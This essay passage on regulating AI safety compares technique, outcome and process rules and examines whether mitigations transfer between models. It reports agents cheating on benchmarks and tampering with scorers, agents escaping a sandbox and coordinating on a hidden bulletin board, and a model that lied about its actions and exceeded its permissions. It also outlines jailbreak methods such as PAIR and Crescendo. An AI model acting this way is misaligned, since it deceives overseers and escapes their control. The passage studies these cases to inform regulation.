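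Developers also have to follow the framework they publish, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A promise in the framework to test every mitigation on every new model would therefore be enforceable. But the law lets each developer decide how much to promise, so a vague framework creates weaker duties than a detailed one.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to an outcome rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it didn't specify how to test for that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's approach. The amended law is also a process rule, relying mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

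Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to provide company or emotional support, are more prescriptive. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. This is a technique rule. A reminder displayed by ordinary software appears whichever model runs the chatbot, but a model instructed to give the reminder may fail to do so. The law doesn't require evidence that reminders change how long young people use the chatbot or how they feel.

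SB 243 also requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but the operator chooses the other measures. The requirement thus combines a process rule with one named technique. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they have made. That number doesn't measure how many people the system failed to refer.

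The law doesn't specifically require operators to retest the protocol when they switch models, even though switching can matter. For example, a companion app that moved to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 would not automatically have received the fix for suicide and self-harm conversations that Anthropic made in claude.ai's system prompt.

A similar New York law requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. Unlike California's break reminders, New York's reminders are for adults as well as minors.

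The table classifies the main provisions by the kind of rule and the evidence they require:

| Provision | Kind of rule | Must the company show that it works on its own model? |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654: filter all training data | Technique | No, only that the data are clean enough |
| GB/T 45654: 90% of answers free of listed risks | Outcome | Yes, for the result but not for each mitigation |
| GB/T 45654: refuse extreme questions and answer others | Outcome | Yes, for the result but not for each mitigation |
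| GB/T 45654: screen users' requests | Technique | No |
| GB/T 45654: reassess after important updates | Process | Yes, by assessing the updated model |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1: acceptable risk and safety margin | Process | It must justify a margin that allows for mitigations failing |
| EU Code, Measure 5.1: appropriate mitigations | Process | Yes, most thoroughly where safety depends on the mitigation |
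| EU Code, Measure 6.2: listed security measures | Technique with an equivalence clause | It must justify any substitute, but there is no set test |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Process | Only as far as its own framework promises |
| California SB 243: break reminders for minors | Technique | No |
| California SB 243: suicide and self-harm protocol | Process with a named technique | No |

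## Whether rules should name techniques or test outcomes

Naming a technique makes a rule easy to enforce, but the rule protects people only if the technique works on each company's model. An outcome rule avoids this problem because a model should fail the test if a mitigation has made it worse. However, the rule is only as good as the test. Regulators of cars, food and pollution have faced the same choice for decades, and their experience is useful because few AI rules have been in force for long.

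### The case for naming techniques

A rule that names a technique is easy to check, because an inspector only has to confirm that the measure is in place. Measuring how many dangerous requests a chatbot answers takes hundreds or thousands of questions, someone to judge the answers, and a new test for each version of the model.

Technique rules also tell companies exactly what to do. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a 2002 workshop at which officials from a dozen US agencies discussed outcome rules with researchers. Participants pointed out that such rules can be expensive for small firms, which have to work out how to comply, and that some firms would rather have exact instructions. A clinic that builds an appointment assistant on a downloadable model is unlikely to employ a safety researcher, but it can install a filter from an approved list.

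Officials can enforce a technique rule before anyone gets hurt. They can do the same with an outcome rule if it requires a test before release, but not if it counts injuries.

Some outcomes have no good test. The workshop participants thought outcome rules were easier to apply when officials could measure performance directly, for example with a sensor in a factory chimney. Nuclear accidents are too rare to measure directly, so officials have to rely on predictions. Theft of a model's weights poses a similar problem, which may be why the EU Code names security measures for it.

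Even critics of technique rules accept some of them. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) oppose fixed rules as the main way to regulate AI. But they would allow a narrow rule for a well-defined risk, such as requiring a chatbot to provide crisis hotline information when a user asks how to harm themselves.

### Compliance without protection

When a mitigation fails to transfer, a company can comply with a rule that names a technique and protect nobody, or even make its model less safe. A law requiring Liu and colleagues' reminder about malicious code would have protected users of Gemini-3-Pro but not users of Seed-OSS, even if both developers had complied. Cheap inspections for the technique are then much less useful, because they show only that the company has installed it.

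Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a regulator who approves the wording of a system prompt certifies what the developer intends, which may differ from what the model does. They also warn that a company could evade regulation by writing a prompt that satisfies the regulator while using fine-tuning, or code hidden in the prompt, to make the model behave differently.

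Coglianese and Crum give an example from outside language models. Even under a ban on using race as an input, an AI system can learn to discriminate from other information that correlates with race, such as postcodes. The ban could also do harm if it kept developers from finding and correcting the discrimination.

A technique can still be worth requiring even if it doesn't work on every model. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment with 22 models, the severe warning cut attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average. A regulator who cared only about total cheating might reasonably have required that warning, even though it had little effect on a few models.

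However, that average counts every model equally, while the public uses some models far more than others. A technique that helped most models could still increase total harm if it backfired on the most popular one. The average also doesn't show that, with the warning, cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is arguably more worrying.

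### The case for outcome rules

An outcome rule lets each company use whatever works on its own model and change its method when it changes its model. The company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, so it may find a cheaper or better solution.

These advantages have made outcome rules popular with American administrations of both parties. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all favoured them. Bush's regulatory office called them "generally superior" to the alternatives.

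A company has less freedom when the rule defines the outcome more precisely. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead compare two rules for plants beside a railway. One requires the railway company to stop the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The vaguer rule leaves more to the judgement of both the company and the inspector. A law that simply required chatbots to be safe would have the same problem. But a very precise outcome rule can amount to a technique rule if only one kind of machine can meet it or if the regulator dictates how the company must calculate the result.

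### Passing the test without being safe

Outcome rules fail when a product can pass the test without being safe. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their computers apparently detected the test equipment. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. Regulators had seen something similar in the 1990s, when truck engines passed a test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Regulators said the engines' computers then changed the fuel mixture on the road to improve responsiveness. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, as the Yale Journal on Regulation recounts.

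An AI model can behave better in a test than in use even if its developer is honest. For example, ordinary questions failed to reveal the misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models, although nobody had designed those models to evade a test. A model that had learned to recognise safety tests could also pass a regulator's test and then behave worse in use.

Agents can also interfere with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

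More ordinary cheating can distort scores too. When given no warning, the models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A law that required extra safeguards above a certain level of hacking ability would therefore need testers to read the records of each run, because the scores alone would exaggerate what many models could do. Even careful monitoring may miss some cases, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as minimums.

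A test can also be too narrow. The first American airbags had to protect crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man. They protected many people, but they killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents because they inflated at a speed suited to a larger body. Regulators now require tests with dummies of several sizes.

Jailbreak tests can go wrong in a similar way. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, studied models trained in repeated rounds. In each round, an automated attacker finds prompts that work, and the developer trains the model to resist them. Within three rounds, attack success fell to a level the researchers considered safe.

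But the protection did not extend to other kinds of attack. The researchers trained separate models against PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies; Crescendo, which builds up to the harmful request over several messages; and AutoDAN, which evolves attack prompts automatically. Each model still failed against at least 10% of attacks of the kinds it had not been trained on. A developer who trained only against the regulator's chosen attacks could pass the test without cheating and still release a vulnerable model.

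Training against several families did not fully solve the problem. The researchers varied the share of harmless examples in the training data and checked whether each model resisted direct harmful requests, answered harmless ones, and resisted attacks from different families. No share they tried produced a model that passed all three checks. For two of the three possible pairs of checks, a model that was not robust would have passed both.

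The choice of attack also affects which models look safest. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks that continued over several messages. For eight of 15 models, the two success rates differed by more than 15 points. In longer conversations, the rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. Under a legal limit of 10%, both models would have passed a single-message test but failed a multi-message one. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better.

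Even a broad test goes out of date as attackers invent new methods and old questions get into training data. Regulators could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but companies would then find it harder to check whether the test was fair.

Rare disasters are harder still, because showing that a failure is rare takes an enormous number of tests. If a model gives dangerous help in a share $p$ of attempts, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent attempts is

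$$(1-p)^n.$$

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs about $3/p$ attempts without a single failure. If the true rate were $p$, a run that long would have no failures only about 5% of the time. A limit of one failure in 100,000 would therefore require about 300,000 attempts. The result would still apply only to the kinds of attempt in the test, and it wouldn't show how often a dangerous answer would lead to a real attack.

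### Testing with and without the mitigation

Passing a test with safeguards in place does not show how dangerous a model would be if those safeguards failed. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposes that companies report both how dangerous the model's abilities are before any safety measures and how well the protected model refuses dangerous requests, including when someone attacks it.

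FAR.AI illustrated the idea with four models that are now old. It did not have access to versions without safety measures, so it used harmless-looking multiple-choice questions to estimate how much each model knew about dangerous chemistry. It then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied:

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
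|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A test of compliance alone would put o1 in the same group as Claude and Gemini. But o1 knew more, so an attacker who got past its safeguards could learn more from it. FAR.AI concluded that o1 looked safe to offer through an API if OpenAI kept the weights secure, while Claude and Gemini might be safe even with wider access. GPT-4o needed stronger protection because it knew a lot and often complied.

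These conclusions depend on limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which FAR.AI chose arbitrarily for the illustration. If the knowledge limit had been 50%, Claude would have been in the same group as o1.

The table doesn't show the effect of any mitigation either, because one column measures whether a model can answer chemistry questions and the other measures whether it agrees to help make a weapon. To learn what o1's safeguards contributed, a tester would have to send the same dangerous requests to o1 without them. FAR.AI recommends giving government safety institutes access to versions of models without safeguards, under strict security.

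Reporting both results would make an outcome rule much more informative. If a model depended heavily on one mitigation, as model A does in the hypothetical example at the start, the regulator could require a second safeguard or more frequent tests. Other companies would also learn which mitigations worked on which models, and they couldn't learn that from a list of models that passed.

### One test for many developers

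Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives some idea of how a common test might work. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 of these scenarios, repeating each version five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer seems to matter. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so a regulator who approved models by developer would have missed most of the difference between these two Google models.

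The gap between those two models is large, but many smaller differences are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. It would pass a legal limit of 5%, but its true rate could easily be above that.

Models also rank differently depending on the risk. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in outside material, but cheated more than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A single safety grade would hide this difference, so an outcome rule would need a separate limit for each risk.

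Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and holds public competitions to collect new attacks. These practices address two of the main weaknesses of fixed tests. In a November 2026 competition, people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to some AI developers. A regulator that relied on such a company would have to decide how much independence to require.

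Because the tracker tests models as their developers release them, it can show that a model cheats often, but not which mitigation would help.

### The case for process rules

Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed techniques and uniform tests both suit AI poorly. General-purpose models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to list every danger in advance. Regulators make rules for broad classes of products, which works best when the products in a class behave alike. The evidence on failed transfer strengthens their argument, because the same safeguard can have different effects even on two chatbots with the same use.

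Coglianese and Crum propose that companies keep AI "on a leash". Each company would identify how its system could cause harm, choose measures, test whether they worked, correct any problems it found, and repeat the process. Regulators could inspect its records, require outside audits or demand tests by people who try to break the system. These requirements would be stricter for systems with more potential for harm. Coglianese and Crum still accept ordinary tests for narrow products, so an AI system that operates a car's brakes should pass the same test as any other braking system.

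Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Toxic pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and illnesses from contaminated food fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. But officials in those cases could measure the pollution or illnesses to see whether the plans were working. They could not do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a company could keep excellent records about a safety prompt that did nothing for its model.

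For this reason, a process rule needs to include outcome tests. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes that outside auditors check how the developer is organised and manages risk, test the model itself, and test the applications that other companies build with it. Testing the applications is important for transfer because those companies may add their own prompts, filters and fine-tuning.

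### A technique with proof that it works

A regulator could name a technique but require each company to show that it works on its own model. Neumann and colleagues come closest to this position, although they don't propose making any particular prompt compulsory. They want companies to document their system prompts, explain each change, and show how reliably the prompt produces the intended behaviour. The tests should cover different contexts and languages, check for unnecessary refusals, and be repeated when the prompt or the setting in which it is used changes.

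Requiring firms to test their models with and without a named technique would reveal most failures to transfer, and it would preserve a role for techniques that experts consider sensible. But it would give up much of the simplicity that makes technique rules attractive, because small firms would have to run these tests.

The rule would also have to define success carefully. A model that gives harmful answers to only 5% of requests could not meet a requirement to cut harmful answers by ten percentage points. A sensible rule would excuse companies from the required reduction if their models already do well without the technique, provided that the technique does no harm.

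### An outcome with required disclosure

Alternatively, a regulator could set a pass mark and require companies to disclose how they reached it. FAR.AI's two results would be part of the disclosure. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* adds requirements to report results on all three of its checks and to list the attack families the company has certified the model against. A buyer could then see, for example, that a model had been tested against PAIR but not Crescendo.

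This combination lets a company choose its methods and makes it harder to pass by preparing for one kind of attack. Its main risk is that attackers could use a public list of tested attacks to guess which ones weren't tested, so a company might give the full list to the regulator and buyers and publish only a summary. The disclosures must also state the exact settings the company tested. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks over longer conversations was 45 points lower when Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode was on.

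### Mandates only outside the model

A more limited proposal is to require only controls outside the model, such as permission limits, input filters and human approval. California already requires break reminders for minors, but only for one kind of product, and there seems to be no prominent advocate of limiting all AI mandates in this way. Governing the model itself has clearer support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes supporters who argue that action at the training and release stages can reduce risks in later uses.

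The case for external controls is that some work much the same way whichever model the company uses. This is a good reason to require permission limits for agents that can make payments or delete files. It is a weaker reason to require filters on answers, because their accuracy can vary with the model. It also doesn't show that the model's own safety can be ignored.

The company that builds an application, rather than the developer of the underlying model, is often responsible for external controls. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which requiring a minimum level of safety only from the application company can make the final product less safe, because the developer then does less to make it safe.

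A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that the developer gives a model a safety level of $\beta_0$, and the application company raises it to $\beta_1$. Customers pay $\beta_1$ for the product, and the two companies share this equally. Each also pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are

$$U_{\text{developer}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{application}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2.$$

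The developer moves first and can predict how the application company will respond:

| Minimum required | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the final product only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.35 for the developer and 0.70 for the final product | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

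With no rule, the application company adds 0.25 of safety whatever the developer does, so the developer gains by adding some too. When the law requires the final product to reach 0.40, the developer can add nothing and leave the application company to supply all of it. That company still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market. The product meets the legal standard but is less safe than it would be without the law.

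Suitable safety minimums for both companies solve the problem in this example, and both earn more. Each can invest in safety knowing that the other can't leave it to do all the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules on the application company can backfire across a broad class of similar cases. They backfire only when the minimum is no higher than the safety level the market would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone.

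The result is a reason to worry about incentives, but it isn't evidence that existing laws have backfired. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that everyone can measure, and assume that the application company builds on whatever safety the developer provides. They acknowledge that real fine-tuning can undo some of the developer's safety training. A filter or prompt may also add much less safety to one model than to another, so an application company may not know whether it can make up for a developer's neglect until it has tested the filter or prompt on that developer's model.

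## Certifying a new model by its similarity to a tested one

Testing every mitigation on every model is expensive, so a regulator may let a company rely partly on its assessment of a similar earlier model. The EU Code of Practice already allows this. Its test of similarity is reasonable when the earlier model was too weak to be dangerous, but much less so when mitigations made that model safe.

### The reference model

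The rules are in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains the purpose of these rules using Anthropic's three sizes of Claude. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

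The company first needs a "safe reference model". A model gets this status separately for each risk, so it could be a reference for cyberattacks but not for mass manipulation. It must meet three requirements:

- It has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report. Alternatively, it was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025.
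- The company has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safety mitigations.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Older models therefore qualify without the full assessment. When the European Commission published the chapter, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Each could now serve as its developer's reference model if nothing suggests its risks are unacceptable. An exception of this kind was hard to avoid, because no company could have completed an assessment under a Code that did not yet exist, but it has no end date. A company could release a small, cheap model with the abilities of a 2025 flagship by comparing it to that flagship, and neither would have had the full assessment.

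### The new model

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- After working through the ways the model could cause harm, the company foresees no materially different scenario from those for the reference model. A model that can operate laboratory equipment would probably fail if the reference model could only chat.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
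- The company knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, deployment or mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

When the company compares scores and looks for differences, it must leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

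A reference model can lose its status, for example if a serious incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped on the new model.

Appendix 2 doesn't say whether a model approved by similarity can serve as the reference for the next model. If it could, a series of small differences might add up to a large one. The better reading is probably that it can't, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have undergone the full assessment, and under the six-month rule the skipped work counts as part of that assessment.

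### What the company no longer has to do

The status lifts several duties:

| Duty | When the status lifts it |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts test the model before release | For each risk the status covers |
| Give independent researchers free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations | For each risk the status covers |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | If the status covers every identified risk |
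| Publish a summary of the model's safety report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | If the model has the status |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed to assess or reduce risk | If all the company's models have the status |

The company must still send the AI Office a report before release justifying its claim of similarity, and it must report serious incidents. The chapter does not expressly excuse it from testing its mitigations on the new model, so an honest and careful company should still discover when a mitigation has failed to transfer.

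What disappears is the outside check, including any independent measurement of what the mitigations contribute.

A company might also read the exemption more broadly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could turn the Code into company policy. For a similar model, it allows "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds". Under the Code, lighter-touch evaluations don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations, and those standards include checking how well mitigations work. A company that copied METR's wording could end up skipping those checks. METR warns that its draft may not fully comply with the Code.

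### What equal scores can show

Suppose a reference model is safe because it lacks the chemistry knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, even with every safeguard switched off. A new model with no more of that knowledge is safe for the same reason, regardless of how it responds to mitigations. In this case, a chemistry score no higher than the reference model's is good evidence that the new model is safe.

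Now suppose the reference model does have dangerous chemistry knowledge, but its safety training makes it refuse to share it. Equal scores on a chemistry test then show only that the new model has about as much of that knowledge. The new model's safety depends on whether the training worked as well on it, which the test doesn't measure.

In FAR.AI's comparison of older models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did equally well on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often. A company that used o1 as the reference for a model like GPT-4o would have found nothing wrong in the chemistry scores.

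Low scores are also less reassuring for some risks than for others. Less knowledge of biology makes a model less useful to a terrorist, but a model that is less capable overall may still be more likely to deceive its users or exceed its instructions.

Light benchmarks can't even establish equal ability very precisely. If two equally able models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Chance alone would put the new model ahead nearly half the time. If the company allowed for this by accepting scores up to 10 points higher, a model that was truly 5 points better would pass about 84% of the time. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 2 points would take about 5,000 questions, which is no longer a light benchmark. (Giving both models the same questions helps somewhat.)

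### Differences that nobody looks for

The condition about known differences gives companies a reason not to measure how a new model responds to a mitigation. A company that measures the response may find a difference and lose the exemption, but it will know of no difference if it never measures.

Other parts of the Code limit this problem. The company must test the new model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and include open-ended tests designed to reveal unexpected behaviour. It must also explain to the AI Office how it met each condition. The phrase "reasonable grounds" arguably prevents the company from ignoring published evidence that its mitigation fails on models like the new one.

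The visibility requirement helps less than it might seem to. The Code presumes that a company has enough visibility into any model it developed itself. For another company's model, it presumes this only if the company has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. This rules out easy comparisons with a competitor's model. Even downloading the weights may not be enough, since developers rarely publish their training data.

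But a company can know exactly how it built a model without knowing how the next one will respond to a mitigation. Da Silva and colleagues compared the architectures of dozens of models and found no feature that explained where steering worked. The requirement also covers only the reference model, but most of the uncertainty is about the new one.

A safety margin works better for scores than for mitigations. To be cautious about chemistry, a company can require the new model to score several points below the reference model. The right margin for an untested response to a safety prompt is much less clear. Liu and colleagues' reminder about malicious code was 92 points more effective on Gemini-3-Pro than on Seed-OSS. A margin that large would exclude almost any model, so the company would learn more by testing the prompt on the new model.

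The Code sets no minimum margin, but the AI Office could set one. The chairs recommended that the Office publish ongoing guidance on compliance and that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

### Whether sharing a developer is enough

The evidence gives little support for a simpler rule that would accept a new model because the same company made the reference model. In Helm and colleagues' experiment, a defence tuned on a model from the same provider did no better than one tuned on a model chosen at random. The Code has no such rule, although its presumption about visibility favours a company's own models.

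Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested one model from each of Google's four Gemma generations. A program started with 400 harmful requests and repeatedly altered them, for example by adding role-play or writing them in code. It kept the most successful attack for each combination of tactic, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran this search three times on each model and counted an attack as successful only if a judge model labelled the answer as harmful and not a refusal. These are the average success rates:

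| Model | Original requests | Evolved attacks, all types | Evolved attacks, cybercrime | Evolved attacks, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was by far the most vulnerable. Its lowest result in three runs was higher than the highest result for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three runs per model are too few to show a statistically significant difference between two models. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them completely separate the high results from the low ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. The judge's labels are another weakness, because a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked.

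Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images as well as text, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training. Google knew about the change, so under the Code it would have been a known difference to consider. But Gemma 4 also processes images and was the least vulnerable of the four, so Google could not have predicted from this difference whether the next model would be more or less safe.

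The results also support the Code's approach of comparing models one risk at a time. Gemma 4 was less vulnerable than Gemma 2 overall and on cybercrime but more vulnerable on misinformation, although the misinformation figure varied widely between runs.

Attacks developed against one generation rarely worked on another. When Mitra replayed attacks developed against the other three generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded, compared with 33.7% of attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A company that tested its new model only with attacks saved from the reference model would therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable the new model is.

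The study measured how vulnerable the released models were, not the effect of any mitigation, and the models also differ in size. It also does not show that the Code would have failed, because newer generations usually score higher on benchmarks and most would not qualify as similar to their predecessors. The study is better evidence against trusting a model based on who made it.

A developer's new model can also behave worse in some ways than one it released only weeks earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. The new model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects,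 according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the same two problems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

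OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's tests. A rule that relied on the developer's record would also have approved the version in between.

GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, so it would probably have failed the Code's benchmark condition. But a smaller model with the same faults could have passed, because capability benchmarks don't measure honesty or respect for instructions. OpenAI found the faults through its own alignment tests. The Code still requires such tests for similar models, but it doesn't require independent tests, which might catch faults that a less careful company missed.

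### Similarity in chemicals and medicines

Regulators in other fields also accept evidence from similar products, but they expect a company to explain why the similarity matters. Under REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, a company can sometimes use test results from one substance to predict the hazards of another, which is called read-across. Annex XI allows this when similar structure makes similar properties likely, for example because the substances share a functional group (a set of atoms that reacts in a characteristic way) or break down into similar products.

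The European Chemicals Agency's guidance on assessing read-across requires a hypothesis that links the substances' structures to the particular hazard, and evidence for it. Suppose the body quickly splits two substances into the same acid, and the acid causes the harm. Tests on one substance then provide good evidence about the other, and the company can test the hypothesis by measuring how quickly the body breaks down each.

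Medicines regulators have a similar procedure for drugs tested in another region. The ICH E5 guideline, adopted in the EU, Japan and the United States, lets a company use foreign trials without repeating all of them. If there is reason to expect a different response in the new population, the company runs a smaller "bridging study" there to check the dose, safety or benefit.

This works because pharmacologists know a good deal about why people respond differently to drugs. A drug cleared mainly through one enzyme is a concern if that enzyme's activity varies genetically between populations. A drug that is cleared in several ways and is safe over a wide range of doses is less of a concern and may not need a bridging study.

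Some external controls on AI are likely to transfer between models. An input filter, for example, blocks the same requests whichever model is behind it, so a company can reuse its measurements of which requests the filter catches. A more capable model may still need a better filter.

Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for safety prompts or safety training. Steering has the beginnings of one. Researchers have translated steering vectors between models in the same family, but they still had to choose new settings for some of the receiving models.

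For these mitigations, a bridging study is a better precedent than read-across. The company would test the new model with and without the mitigation, using some attacks developed against that model. Appendix 2 could require this whenever the reference model's safety depends on a mitigation, and keep the current exemption for models that would be safe without one. An independent tester could run the comparison for much less than a full assessment costs. A company could also no longer qualify by leaving the mitigation's effect unmeasured.

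## Predicting and testing a mitigation on a new model

The necessary size of a bridging study depends on how much the mitigation's effect varies between models. A short check of the next model may be enough if the effect was similar on every earlier one, but a full test is needed if it varied widely. A published average does not show this variation, but researchers can often use the same data to calculate a range for the effect on the next model.

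### Why the average is a poor forecast

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials of one treatment. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of results. The first comes from eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, which gave consistent results. The second comes from 80 invented studies whose effects vary widely in size and direction. The two sets have the same average, and they have the same confidence interval because the larger number of studies in the second makes up for their disagreement. But a doctor could expect a ninth albumin trial to give a result close to the average, while an 81st invented study might show a large benefit or serious harm.

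A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. It narrows as they test more models, even if the models continue to differ. A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect on one new model should fall. For $k$ models whose effects have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the two intervals are

$$\text{confidence: } \bar{x} \pm \frac{t\,s}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

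The multiplier $t$ depends on $k$ and the chosen confidence level, and is 2.18 for 13 models at 95%. Under the square root, the 1 represents the differences between models and the $1/k$ represents uncertainty about the average. Testing more models shrinks only the $1/k$ term, so a 95% prediction interval never gets much narrower than two standard deviations either side of the mean.

### A forecast for a fourteenth model

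Zong and colleagues' safety prompt lowered the attack success rate on 13 models by an average of 1.22 percentage points. They report an effect size of 0.31, which is that average divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.22 / 0.31 = 3.94 points. This fits their p-value, because an average 0.31 standard deviations from zero across 13 models gives a p-value of about 0.29.

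The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −3.6 to +1.2 percentage points. The prediction interval for a fourteenth model runs from about −10 to +8. If that model started near the average attack success rate of 40%, the prompt could prevent a quarter of the successful attacks or add a fifth more.

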